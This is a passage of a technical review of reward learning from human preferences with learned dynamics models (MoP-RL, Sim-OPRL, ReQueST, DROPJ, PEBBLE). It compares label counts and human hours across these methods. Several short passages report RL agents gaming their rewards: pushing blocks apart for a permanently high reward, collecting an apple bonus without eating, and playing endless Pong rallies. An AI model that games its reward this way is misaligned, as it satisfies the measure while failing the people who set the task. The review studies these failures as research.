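A planner normally throws these imagined trajectories away, but MoP-RL shows some of them to the labeller. At one random moment in each episode, it saves elites from the last round and a sample of the rejected trajectories from earlier rounds. Clips from the last round alone would look so alike that people would struggle to compare them. But the last round contains the behaviour the current reward model favours, so if the model has learned something wrong, the labeller can vote against it before the robot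 has done much of it for real. The earlier system ReQueST also asked people about imagined trajectories, but required them to judge every state.

From the saved clips, MoP-RL picks the pairs with the highest information gain. This is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward r were known:

$$I=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big]$$

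H is entropy, measured here in bits, and several reward networks trained on the same labels stand in for the possible values of r. Suppose one network assigns −0.5 to each step on the flowers, another assigns −2.5, and both assign 3 to reaching the charger. In clip A the robot crosses two squares of flowers and reaches the charger. In clip B it stays on the path and doesn't reach the charger, for a total of 0. The networks give clip A totals of 2 and −2, so they predict that the owner will choose it with probability 0.88 and 0.12. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of one bit. Each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0.53 bits, so the expected information gain from asking the owner is the difference, 0.47 bits. If the two clips are nearly identical, the answer is also unpredictable, but the gain is zero because both networks predict a probability of 0.5.

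### A head start from demonstrations

If someone supplies a few demonstrations, MoP-RL can also train the reward network before asking a person any questions, by adapting an older method called D-REX. A network learns to copy the demonstrator's actions, and the system runs that network inside the dynamics model, replacing some of its actions with random ones. More randomness usually means worse behaviour, so the system can rank the runs without asking anyone. It places less random runs above more random ones, and the demonstrations above them all. The original D-REX made its noisy runs in the real environment, where they could cause damage.

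### The same labels, fewer training rollouts

Liu and colleagues compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a model-free method that also explores before it collects labels. In the itch-scratching task, a simulated robot arm has to find an itch on a person's arm and press gently.

| Task and labels | Method | Exploration rollouts | Training rollouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze, 60 | PEBBLE | 150 | 200 | 100% success |
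| | MoP-RL | 1,000 | 30 | 100% |
| | MoP-RL, 2 demonstrations | 1,000 | 18 | 100% |
| Maze from images, 1,000 | PEBBLE | 5,000 | 3,300 | 0% |
| | MoP-RL | 2,000 | 800 | 25% |
| | MoP-RL, 10 demonstrations | 2,000 | 800 | 69% |
| Itch scratching, 80 | PEBBLE | 150 | 100 | reward −46.1 |
| | MoP-RL | 2,500 | 8 | reward −26.9 |

The success rates come from 16 test runs and the rewards from four, so both are rough estimates. In the small maze, MoP-RL without demonstrations failed every test after 18 training rollouts and passed 9 of the 16 after 24. PEBBLE passed 13 after 100 rollouts. The results for a fourth task, teaching a one-legged robot to do a backflip, include an example of a successful flip but no success rate or comparison.

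Both methods had the same number of labels within each task, so the table can't show how many labels MoP-RL saves. The image maze comes closest to showing a saving, because with 1,000 labels MoP-RL had some success there and PEBBLE had none. But PEBBLE's creators had tested it only on low-dimensional inputs, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to images themselves. It may have failed because it could not learn to act from images, in which case more labels would not have helped. Measuring a saving would require varying the number of labels until both methods did equally well.

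The demonstrations look like a more promising way to save labels. In the image maze, adding ten demonstrations raised the number of successful tests from 4 to 11 with no extra comparisons. But demonstrations are also human input, and the label count doesn't include them.

The labels came from a program that had access to the true reward and made no errors. It skipped any pair whose true rewards were too close, to imitate people who can't decide. Liu and colleagues list both the synthetic labels and the lack of noise as limitations.

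### How many users does it take to break even?

Including rollouts outside training, MoP-RL used 1,030 rollouts with one user in the small maze, while PEBBLE used 350. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learning the dynamics may take a lot of data, and suggest using the same learned dynamics for several users, since the dynamics don't depend on what each user wants.

Suppose u people each want something different from the same robot in the same maze, and every one of them is as easy to satisfy as the first. Both methods explore once and then train separately for each person. They use the same number of rollouts when

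$$1000+30u=150+200u$$

which gives u = 5, with 1,150 rollouts each. From the sixth user on, MoP-RL is ahead by another 170 rollouts per person. With two demonstrations from each user, it is already slightly ahead at five.

This assumes that rollouts in the different phases are about equally long and that PEBBLE's exploration can also be reused, which seems reasonable because that exploration involves no reward. If PEBBLE had to explore again for every user, MoP-RL would be ahead from the fourth user on. Liu and colleagues did not test reuse across users, and reuse would fail if a later user wanted something the exploration had missed.

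The results were quite different on the other tasks. In the image maze, MoP-RL used fewer rollouts than PEBBLE even for a single user, at 2,800. PEBBLE used 8,300, or 5,300 when it explored less, and failed both times. For itch scratching, MoP-RL used about ten times as many rollouts as PEBBLE (2,508 against 250) but scored better, and nobody knows how many PEBBLE would have needed to match that score.

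None of this reduces the labels. Five users of the small maze would have to answer 300 questions between them with either method.

### Simulated questions from recorded data

Sometimes the agent can't explore at all. A hospital won't let a program try random treatments, but it may have records of thousands of past treatments. Pace and colleagues designed Sim-OPRL for this situation, and they did count the labels it used.

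Sim-OPRL trains five dynamics models, each on a different random sample of the recordings. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Train five reward models on random samples of the labels collected so far.
2. For each reward model, find the policy that would be best in the learned dynamics, with a penalty wherever the dynamics models disagree.
3. Run each of these policies ten times in the learned dynamics.
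4. Find the two trajectories, from different policies, whose comparison the reward models disagree about most, and ask a person which is better.

Each of the five policies would be the right choice if its reward model were correct, so the questions concern behaviour that might be best. When the labels run out, the system searches for one policy that does well under the average reward model, again with penalties for disagreement.

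*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) introduced the alternative, OPRL, which takes its clips straight from the recordings. It can pick pairs of clips at random or choose those that its reward models disagree about most.

Pace and colleagues prove a bound for each method on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Both bounds have the same term for errors in the dynamics. For a reward that is linear in d known features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the terms for errors in the reward after N labels are

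$$\text{OPRL: }\;\alpha\,\kappa\,C_R\sqrt{d/N}\qquad\qquad\text{Sim-OPRL: }\;\kappa\sqrt{d/N}$$

As before, κ is large when the labels are nearly certain and so carry little information. C_R compares the reward models' disagreement about the best policy's behaviour with their disagreement about typical recorded clips. It is large when few of the recordings resemble the best behaviour. α is at most 1 and reflects the benefit of picking uncertain pairs. With a C_R of 3 and an α of 1, OPRL's bound requires nine times as many labels. Sim-OPRL avoids the C_R factor because it can generate near-optimal behaviour that is missing from the recordings.

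Both bounds seem to be too small by a factor of √d. The proofs bound the average error of any single plausible reward model, then apply that bound to the average of the largest disagreement among all plausible models. With linear rewards, the second average can be √d times larger. Correcting for this raises Sim-OPRL's requirement from about κ²d to about κ²d² labels for a given accuracy, the same as REGIME's. The correction doesn't change the comparison between Sim-OPRL and OPRL, because both proofs use the same step.

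The bound also implies that a more accurate dynamics model can reduce the number of labels needed. If the target is to fall short by at most ε, and errors in the dynamics account for ε_T, then errors in the reward can account for at most ε − ε_T, and the number of labels needed grows with 1/(ε − ε_T)². For a target of 20 points, eliminating a 10-point shortfall from dynamics errors reduces the number of labels by a factor of four. Pace and colleagues found in a toy problem that the number of labels fell as they added recordings.

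### What the label counts show

The next table gives the average number of labels each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A program generated the labels from the true reward.

| Task | Recorded clips, random | Recorded clips, most uncertain | Sim-OPRL | Real rollouts (PbOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-shaped toy problem | 32 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 105 | 66 | 49 | 32 |
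| Four-room maze | 92 | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Running robot | 108 | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment | not reached | 642 | 225 | 75 |

Sim-OPRL needed 23% to 30% fewer labels than a method that labels the most uncertain recorded clips in the grid world, the maze and the running task. It needed 65% fewer in the sepsis simulator, where the agent chooses among antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The results are averaged over six runs, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first three tasks barely avoid overlapping. The advantage also depends on the stopping point. With exactly 30 labels in the running task, Sim-OPRL scored 49 and the other method scored 47, which is no real difference.

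These savings come from asking better questions. The OPRL methods in this experiment also had a dynamics model and a reward model trained on separate data, and they used both to find their final policy. Since every method in the table uses a separated system, the table doesn't show how many labels a system would need without the separation.

PbOP, which Pace and colleagues adapted from a theoretical algorithm, is the closest comparison to a method that learns rewards and dynamics together. It needed no more labels than Sim-OPRL in any task. It uses labels on rollouts from the real environment and adds each rollout to its transition data, so its dynamics model improves while it learns the reward. The other methods could not get this extra data. PbOP's results suggest that an agent that is free to explore should keep exploring while people provide labels, even if it does not need those labels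 to learn the dynamics.

Low label counts can also reflect an easy benchmark. Shin and colleagues took 17 standard sets of recordings, replaced every reward with the same constant, and trained an agent on each. In many cases the agent did as well as with the true rewards. On expert recordings of the running robot, it scored 511 with the constant reward and 468 with the true one. An agent that copies good recordings doesn't need to know what people want, so a method could appear to succeed there with no labels. Shin and colleagues kept only five of the 17 sets for their main tests, including the recordings of random behaviour used for the running task in the table. On that task, 30 labels on random pairs gave a score of only 17, so the choice of questions clearly mattered.

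### Why ask about near-optimal behaviour?

The question about crossing the flowers was worth 0.47 bits, but the answer would improve the reward model without changing what the robot does. Whether the penalty for stepping on the flowers is 0.5 or 2.5, the best policy is to go round them, provided there is a way round. Sim-OPRL would not request this label, because the same route is best under both reward models and it avoids the flowers.

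Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, also object that a learner using information gain wastes questions trying to pin down every reward parameter, since many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. They describe an earlier remedy by Wilde and colleagues, which looks for two plausible rewards such that acting on one would turn out very badly if the other were true, then shows the person the best trajectory for each. This is difficult, Ellis and colleagues point out, because the learner must be able to find the best trajectory for any reward. With a dynamics model learned in advance, the learner can do this without taking more steps in the environment, although it still needs computing time.

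This objection applies less to MoP-RL than its use of information gain might suggest. The method's clips come from a planner that already searches for high reward, so many of the questions concern behaviour that the current reward model scores highly. Questions drawn from the rejected trajectories of earlier rounds are more likely to have no effect on the policy.

Sim-OPRL differs from OPRL in both where its clips come from and how it chooses them, and the label counts alone don't show which difference matters more. The toy problem suggests that the source can matter a great deal. All its recordings pass through the same bad state, and a penalty that both clips incur largely cancels out of the comparison, so the learner is slow to detect it. A simulated clip can avoid the bad state, so comparing it with a clip that passes through that state reveals the penalty directly. Sim-OPRL needed about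 four labels on this problem and requested them in batches of four, so it must often have succeeded with comparisons chosen before any labels could indicate which policies were promising.

The original OPRL may have less trouble with such cases than this version, which compares whole trajectories. Shin and colleagues cut the recordings into short clips, so a clip can leave out a state that every full recording contains. They used these clips to teach an agent to circle a maze anticlockwise, though the recordings were of random trips between points and none included a full circuit.

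There is also evidence that the choice of clips matters when their source stays the same. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asks only about recorded clips but selects them for what they reveal about the best policy. For each of several reward models, the system learns a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. It then asks for a label on the pair of clips whose difference in value varies most across the models. If the robot would go round the flowers anyway, differences in how the models score them have little effect on these values. Yang and colleagues report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten labels. Part of the improvement may come from another change, which makes the agent give less weight to distant rewards where its estimates vary.

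OPRIDE can do this without a dynamics model because its value functions learn directly from the recorded transitions. Like Sim-OPRL, it uses unlabelled experience to work out which questions matter. A separate dynamics model is one way to do that, and it can also produce clips nobody has recorded.

### The price of choosing every question in advance

REGIME chooses its questions in advance, so it can't rule out poor policies along the way and must learn enough about the reward to compare any two candidate policies. Sim-OPRL drops a policy once none of its reward models recommends it. The experiments suggest that this should save labels, but Pace and colleagues did not test REGIME, and after the correction above the two methods have bounds of the same order.

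Choosing the questions in advance is convenient because the labels can be collected in a single batch, and it lets several users answer the same questions. But adapting the questions over a few rounds may give most of the benefit of adapting them more often. In the sepsis task, Sim-OPRL collected labels in batches of 100 and used 225 on average, so it usually revised its questions only once or twice.

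Broad questions also make sense if the reward has to work somewhere else later. If a robot has only asked about the best routes through one garden, the answers may not show whether the penalty for each step on the flowers is 0.5 or 2.5. That difference would matter if the owner moved the hedges so that the only way to the charger crossed the flowers. Ellis and colleagues tested such transfer by learning a reward for feeding a patient with one make of simulated robot arm and applying it to another. They chose questions by how well the answers would settle the comparisons that matter on the second arm. With simulated answers, this did better than choosing them by information gain on all three of their measures of how well the learned reward matched the true one.

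If the clips are varied enough, choosing pairs carefully may add little. Kazantzidis and colleagues had a person drive a car inside the learned simulator, then drew pairs of clips from those drives at random. In early trials, other ways of picking pairs gave no significant advantage. They also criticise MoP-RL for the computing time its planner needs to generate clips, whereas Liu and colleagues describe the clips as free. Both can be right, because the clips take almost no extra computing time when the robot is planning its own actions anyway. If a system runs the planner only to produce questions, all of the planner's computing time is extra, and the labeller has to wait.

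## What happened when real people gave the feedback?

In most of the experiments so far, a program with access to the true reward answered the agent's questions, so the answers took no human time and had none of the errors people make when they get bored or misread a clip. Two projects that learned the dynamics separately used real people and reported how long the work took. In one, people spent 16 times as long on the dynamics as on the reward. Both projects build on ReQueST, a system originally tested only with simulated users.

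### Questions about imagined accidents

An agent that learns by trial and error has to drive onto the grass to find out that it shouldn't. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, designed ReQueST to ask about such mistakes without making them. The agent first acts at random, and the system trains a generative model on the recordings. This combines a dynamics model with a model of how episodes start, so it gives a probability p(τ) for any trajectory τ. ReQueST then searches for the trajectory that maximises

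$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau)$$

and shows it to the user. J measures how useful the question would be, and ReQueST uses four versions of it:

- Uncertainty, which is high when several reward networks disagree about the trajectory.
- High predicted reward. If the reward model overrates some behaviour, the user sees it and can object before the agent tries it for real.
- Low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states.
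- Novelty, or distance from the trajectories the user has already labelled.

The user labels every step as good, neutral or unsafe, and each label stands for a fixed reward. In a car-racing game, the rewards were 10, 0 and −1, respectively.

The term with λ penalizes unrealistic clips. If λ is zero, an imagined garden robot can jump through a hedge whenever that makes a better question. A large λ restricts the search to clips that are likely under the generative model. The best setting varied by task. A simple navigation task needed the impossible jumps, while in car racing ReQueST did best when the dynamics model could have produced every clip. Reddy and colleagues point out that users may find unrealistic clips hard to judge.

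The navigation task had a goal and a trap. During training the agent started far from the trap, but in the tests it started in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. When the simulated user labelled only real trajectories, the reward model learned nothing about the trap, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time. With ReQueST, the user also labelled positions inside the trap. The reward model then classified every unsafe state correctly, and the resulting agent never entered one. ReQueST also exposed an error in the reward model. In the first labelled examples the goal was up and to the right of the start, and the reward model extrapolated that going even further in that direction was good. The first queries with high predicted reward were therefore positions in the far corner, which the user labelled neutral.

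This test suited ReQueST because Reddy and colleagues moved the agent's starting point between training and testing to make the trap matter, programmed the dynamics by hand and let each question place the agent anywhere on the map. When the starting point stayed the same, ReQueST did no better than labelling real trajectories. The car-racing result is stronger evidence because the system learned its dynamics from images and faced the same conditions in training and testing. ReQueST still did better than labelling real drives, which rarely included unsafe states. Removing the low-reward questions hurt performance more than removing any other kind.

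The imagined questions did not make exploration safe, since random driving can cause real accidents. Reddy and colleagues suggested training the dynamics model on safe demonstrations, or reusing it for many later tasks so that the exploration would not have to be repeated for each one.

### Twenty contractors and three apples

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had people do both the exploring and the labelling. Their agent moves around a simulated arena, which it sees in the first person, and eats apples by walking up to them. Two apples are in the open, and a third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In one version the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

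Twenty contractors explored the arena with a keyboard, under instructions to visit as many parts of it from as many angles as possible without falling off. The researchers trained a dynamics model on the recordings and used it to generate clips of 50 steps. A contractor watched each clip and drew a reward sketch, a curve that gives a reward between −1 and 1 for every moment. The curve was supposed to rise as the agent approached an apple and drop to the bottom as soon as the agent came close to the edge. The first 500 clips showed random actions. For the other 200, the system searched for trajectories with high or low predicted reward, two of the four kinds of query in the original ReQueST.

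| What people produced | Contractors | Hours each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 500 reward sketches, first round | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 200 reward sketches, second round | 1 | 2 | 2 |

These figures may understate the work on the reward. Rahtz and colleagues also say that each sketch took about 90 seconds, or 17.5 hours for all 700. The table leaves out the time the researchers spent finding and correcting bad sketches. It is also unclear whether the 160 hours of exploration cover one version of the arena or all six. If they cover all six and the sketches cover only one, sketching for every version would take 60 to 105 hours, still less than the exploration took.

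The finished agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent taking random actions ate one and fell off in about half its episodes. Rahtz and colleagues also trained a model-free agent on the true reward, with a penalty for falling. It learned to eat all three apples, but only after falling more than 900 times, even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all due to contractors' mistakes during exploration.

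The agent could learn about the edge without those mistakes. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, then repeated the training and the sketching, the agent's safety did not change significantly. It could learn from near misses, because the contractors gave the lowest reward just for being close to the edge. This would not work where danger comes without warning. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, a situation that can go from safe to unsafe almost instantly.

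However, the count of falls excludes any that happened while the researchers were choosing the settings of their reward model, which they did by testing agents in the real arena. A project with a real robot could not safely tune a reward model that way.

In another version of the arena, the agent received its reward through the distance between two blocks that it could move. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart to get a permanently high reward and hardly ate any apples. The ReQueST agent, which took its reward from the sketches instead, was the only one that could do the task.

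The agent's reward did not come entirely from people. An agent that only maximised the sketched reward would walk up to an apple and stay there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that paid a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when an apple disappears. The agent sometimes collected the bonus without eating, by approaching an apple, turning sharply away and then looking back to do it again.

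The researchers also tried the simpler labels of the original ReQueST, using "good" only for the moment of eating an apple. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed this, so the reward model had almost no examples of success, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. The sketches worked better because they also gave a reward for getting closer to an apple.

### When exploration is most of the work

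The reward accounted for 10 of the 170 hours in the table, or 6%. Halving the number of sketches would save 5 hours, while halving the exploration would save 80. More sketches would hardly have helped, because the number of apples eaten stopped rising after about 250 sketches.

Exploring the arena safely required human skill, so most of the human time went to collecting transitions, which other experiments assume takes no human effort. Learning rewards separately from dynamics had shifted the human work from giving feedback to collecting transitions.

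Reusing the recordings for new tasks in the same arena would help. If each new task took another 10 hours of sketches, the total time spent on the reward would equal the time spent on exploration at the sixteenth task. Rahtz and colleagues also suggest recording people at work they already do, which would add no accidents and little extra labour.

Such recordings may not cover enough states. A dynamics model also needs examples of the states an agent might reach by mistake, and people who are good at a job rarely visit those. Even the contractors, who were told to explore, sometimes stood idle or walked in a straight line. The researchers describe the task as extremely monotonous, and some contractors reported mild motion sickness during one round. Very few people could provide safe recordings of a task like flying a helicopter.

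### A person drives in the learned simulator

DROPJ (July 2026), which Kazantzidis and colleagues trained on their own recorded drives, plays the same car-racing game as ReQueST. The name stands for dream-world reward learning from one-shot human preferences and justifications, where the "dream world" is the learned simulator.

The user has to wait while ReQueST searches for each clip it shows. DROPJ instead takes pairs of 20-step clips from a person's drives in the learned simulator. Ten drives of about 30 seconds each were enough. The driver went off the road on purpose, since this could do no damage in the simulator.

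For each pair of clips, the labeller says whether each clip is safe. If only one is safe, the system records a preference for it. If neither is safe, the system records a tie. If both are safe, the labeller also says which is better, but this answer counts for less because the target μ for the preferred clip in the preference loss function is 0.75 instead of 1.

The loss for a single pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals μ. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this happens when the gap between the clips' total rewards is

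$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

With a μ of 0.75, the ideal gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. With a μ of 1, the ideal gap is infinite, so training keeps widening it. If the garden robot's owner marked the flower beds as unsafe, the penalty for crossing them could grow far larger than any gain from a shorter route.

Kazantzidis and colleagues state a theorem that reward models trained this way prioritize safety over other goals. Their proof compares the effect of the two kinds of label on an uncertain prediction. At a predicted probability of 0.5, the slope of the loss is twice as steep for a safety label as for an ordinary one. This explains which way training pushes the reward model, but it doesn't guarantee that the car will stay on the road.

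To drive in the real game, the system tries 15 plausible action sequences in the learned simulator, carries out the first four steps of the best one, then plans again.

### What the safety reasons changed

The game gives 10 points for each new patch of track and subtracts one for each step on the grass. The conference version of the work, *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications* by Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), reports mean scores over ten test drives. The car trained with safety reasons scored 2,097 and spent 0.0% of its steps on the grass. The car trained with preferences alone scored 2,423 and spent 6.3% of its steps there. A model-free agent trained on the true reward scored about 2,800.

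Both differences between the two preference-trained cars were statistically significant. The car trained with safety reasons slowed down for bends, while the other often didn't and sometimes spun out. The safety questions added only about four minutes to an hour of labelling.

The value of 0.75 was not critical. With safety labels kept at 1, the researchers tried 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 for the ordinary labels, and the car never spent more than about 1% of its steps on the grass.

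One person gave the answers behind these scores. A second person later went through the same 600 questions, and the resulting car scored 2,086 and also stayed off the grass. Where both gave an answer, they disagreed on 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. This is encouraging, but both knew the labelling rules well, and two people are too few to show how a typical user would do. Both skipped 172 of the 600 questions, some because the clips were ambiguous and others because the learned simulator had produced visual errors. This approach therefore takes extra time, because people have to view some imagined clips that nobody can judge.

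Mistakes about safety did far more damage than mistakes about driving style. When Kazantzidis and colleagues randomly changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, the car scored somewhat lower but still almost never left the road. When they changed more than 15% of the answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip, its driving collapsed.

A harder version of the game adds potholes and other cars, and gives each danger its own label value. Reducing the values for potholes and collisions from 1 to 0.98 almost eliminated driving on the grass but increased both pothole hits and collisions. Such a small change can matter because a μ of 0.98 limits the target gap to ln 49, or about 3.9, while a μ of 1 sets no limit. Reducing the value for collisions alone also led the car into more potholes, since a collision often pushed it into one. A user who ranks dangers this way therefore also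 needs some idea of how one leads to another.

### Less waiting, and better feedback

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ran ReQueST with a person, using the same dynamics model. The computer took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to generate each 50-step clip. The best ReQueST model, judged on both score and safety, used 75 clips, so the person had to wait about four hours. The person then spent another 102 minutes giving 3,675 labels, one step at a time. DROPJ took 71 minutes, with 5 spent driving in the simulator and 66 answering 500 questions. Faster hardware would shorten ReQueST's waiting time, though more complex tasks could lengthen it again.

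In an intermediate version, a person drove in the simulator, as in DROPJ, but then labelled single steps, as in ReQueST. This version scored higher than ReQueST on average, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.06), and the time on the grass did not differ. Comparisons made a clearer difference, and after 20 minutes of feedback, every version that used them scored well above the one that used single-step labels. Most of the improvement in driving therefore came from using comparisons, while having a person drive mainly saved waiting time.

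This is consistent with Reddy and colleagues' finding that searching for questions works better than taking random actions in the simulator, because human drivers don't act randomly and know where to find a sharp bend or the edge of the road. The clips from human drives were also more varied than ReQueST's.

### Counting the hours

| | Reddy and colleagues | Rahtz and colleagues | Kazantzidis and colleagues (DROPJ) |
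|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the dynamics data | Mostly random actions | 20 contractors exploring safely | Researchers playing the game |
| Who gave the labels | A program | One contractor per round | One person, then a second as a check |
| What they judged | Single steps | Imagined clips, by drawing a reward curve | Pairs of imagined clips, with safety reasons |
| Human time on the dynamics | None | 160 hours | About 5 hours |
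| Human time on the reward | None | 10 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Total human time | None | 170 hours | About 6 hours |

The totals are not quite comparable because the estimate of 5 hours for DROPJ covers only playing time, while the 160 hours are paid time. The contractors' recordings last at most 63 hours, so each hour of recording took more than two and a half hours of paid time. At that rate, the DROPJ recordings would have taken about 13 hours of paid time.

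The table shows how human time was divided, but not how much time learning rewards separately from dynamics saved, because neither study with real people trained an agent from human feedback without a dynamics model. The model-free agents in both studies learned from the true reward, which required no labelling.

The dynamics model also took far more computing to train for the apple arena than for the simple racing game. The racing game took one graphics processor about 10 hours, while each version of the arena took eight processors about two weeks, or roughly 2,700 processor-hours. The planner was slow as well, taking about 15 minutes to complete an episode that a person could play in 15 seconds.

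In the racing game, learning the reward took about 19% of the human time, and this share grew when the task got harder. For the version with potholes and other cars, Kazantzidis and colleagues increased the recordings only from 600 to 800, but the questions from 500 to 1,500 and the simulator driving from 5 minutes to 30. At nine seconds per question, the reward took more than four hours and the recordings nearly seven, so the reward's share was about 39%.

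The researchers may also have collected far more recordings than the simple track needed. With only 25 recordings, or about 12 minutes of play, the learned simulator could barely reproduce a bend, yet the car trained with safety reasons did only slightly worse. With 10 recordings, the car could hardly drive. If the researchers had stopped at 25, learning the reward would have taken about 85% of the human time.

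In the apple arena, Rahtz and colleagues measured how the dynamics model's prediction errors fell as it received more data, but not how many apples the agent ate when the model received less. They used 160 hours of exploration, so the agent may have needed less than that.

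## How often should each learner be updated?

In both projects with real people, the dynamics model finished training before anyone judged a clip. Many other systems keep updating their models while the agent learns. Each learner then needs its own update schedule, because transitions and labels take different amounts of effort to collect and go out of date for different reasons.

### Three clocks

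A system that learns both models can update the dynamics model, the reward model and the policy at different rates. The policy usually updates most often. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the agent played 16 copies of a game at once and updated its policy after every five steps in each.

A system can refit its reward model often while asking people few questions, because refitting on existing labels takes only computing time, but collecting new ones takes human time. The Atari reward model processed about one label for every 10 steps the agent took, or about 5 million in a full run, counting repeats. It had only 5,500 human labels, so it used each one about 900 times on average.

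### What puts a model out of date

A dynamics model can go out of date because the agent reaches states that the model's data don't cover, as when the garden robot first enters the far half of the maze. The old transitions are still correct, and the model only needs data from the new states. A model can also go out of date because the world changes. If rain makes the wheels slip three times in ten instead of once in ten, the transitions from dry days are misleading, and the system has to discard them or give them less weight.

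A reward model goes out of date when the policy reaches behaviour that nobody has judged. Suppose every labelled clip shows the robot wandering near its starting square. Once it learns to head for the charger, it may start driving over a garden hose that appears in none of those clips. The owner's wishes haven't changed, but the old labels contain no evidence about hoses, so refitting the reward model on them will not help.

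The policy goes out of date whenever either model changes.

### A square-root rule

The following rule is an illustration devised for this report, not a published result. Suppose that each update costs c, and that afterwards the loss from using an ageing model grows from zero at a constant rate g. If the updates are a time T apart, the loss reaches gT just before the next one and averages gT/2. Spreading the cost of the update over the same interval gives an average cost of

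$$\frac{c}{T}+\frac{gT}{2}$$

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their slopes cancel when c/T² = g/2, so the cheapest interval is

$$T=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{g}}$$

Suppose a batch of transitions takes 1 unit of resources to collect, a batch of labels takes 100, and the dynamics and reward models both age at a rate of 0.02, with time measured in thousands of steps. The system should then update the dynamics model every 10,000 steps and collect labels every 100,000. It collects labels only 10 times less often than it updates the dynamics model, even though a batch of labels takes 100 times the resources.

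But the dynamics model should be updated less often than the reward model if it ages more than 100 times as slowly. At a rate of 0.00005, for instance, its best interval is 200,000 steps, twice the interval for labels. If the physics is fixed and the agent has already explored the environment thoroughly, g is close to zero for the dynamics, and the system can stop updating that model.

The update interval only needs to be roughly right. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the average cost by only 25%, but making it ten times longer or shorter raises the cost fivefold.

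In practice, a batch of labels rarely repairs the reward model completely, and nobody knows g in advance. Even a refit that needs no human time can disrupt the policy, which then has to adapt to the new model.

### Labels at a falling rate

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes asynchronously. One acted in the environment and trained the policy, another sent pairs of clips to people, and the third fitted the reward model.

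The researchers collected many of the labels early. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons also showed an untrained policy. The researchers trained the reward model on these before the agent started learning, to reduce the risk that a poor reward model would leave the agent with bad habits it couldn't unlearn. After that, the labelling rate fell roughly in proportion to 1/(t + t₀), where t is the number of frames so far and t₀ was 5 million for Atari. The rate was therefore about half its initial value after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million.

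Under the square-root rule, intervals should grow in proportion to t if the reward model becomes outdated at a rate proportional to 1/t². The policy tends to change less as training goes on, but Christiano and colleagues did not measure how quickly the need for labels declined.

Christiano and colleagues did test collecting all the labels at the start of training. Performance was poor, because the reward model learned only part of the true reward and the agent then maximised that part. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback while the agent learns.

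This experiment compared two extremes, and the clips labeled early all showed an untrained policy. Collecting the labels in one batch might still work if the clips are more varied. In the racing game, for example, one batch of questions about varied simulated drives was enough to train a car to drive well.

### PEBBLE

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) dealt with the uninformative early clips by letting the agent explore before anyone answered a question. For its first 10,000 steps, the agent earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, measured by the distance to the k-th nearest state in its memory. The first clips people see are then more varied than those of an agent acting at random.

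Labelling then takes place in sessions. On the simulated walking and running tasks, sessions occurred every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. With 140 questions per session, a budget of 1,400 labels lasts ten sessions. After each session, the system refits its reward model on all the labels collected so far.

PEBBLE also stores every transition and trains the policy on old and new ones together. It labels each transition with a reward from the current reward model, and recalculates all the stored rewards when that model changes. The stored states, actions and next states remain valid because they depend only on the dynamics. PEBBLE therefore benefits from separating reward from dynamics even though it never learns a dynamics model.

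On a task with a four-legged robot, recalculating the rewards improved performance significantly, and exploring first improved it further. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 labels from a program and matched an agent trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the method of Christiano and colleagues with a newer learning algorithm. Even with up to 2,100 labels, it did not match a version of itself trained on the true reward. That method discards old experience, partly to make it less sensitive to a changing reward. In another test, a simulated walker had learned to hop along on one leg under the benchmark's reward. It learned to use both legs after Lee and colleagues answered 200 questions themselves.

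Fixed sessions are also convenient for people. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers answered 20 questions every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps of a window-opening task, or 400 in total.

The next table compares these schedules with those of systems that learn the dynamics.

| System | Dynamics model | New labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | None | Throughout, at a falling rate | Refitted continually |
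| PEBBLE (walking and running) | None | Every 20,000 steps until the budget runs out | Refitted after each session |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | Updated every round | Every round | Updated every round |
| MoP-RL | Trained first, then frozen | During policy training | Updated with the labels |
| REGIME | Trained first | One batch | Fitted once |

MoP-RL and REGIME treat g as zero for the dynamics. REGIME also treats it as zero for the reward, because its questions already cover the differences between all the policies it might choose.

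### Does the timing of labels matter?

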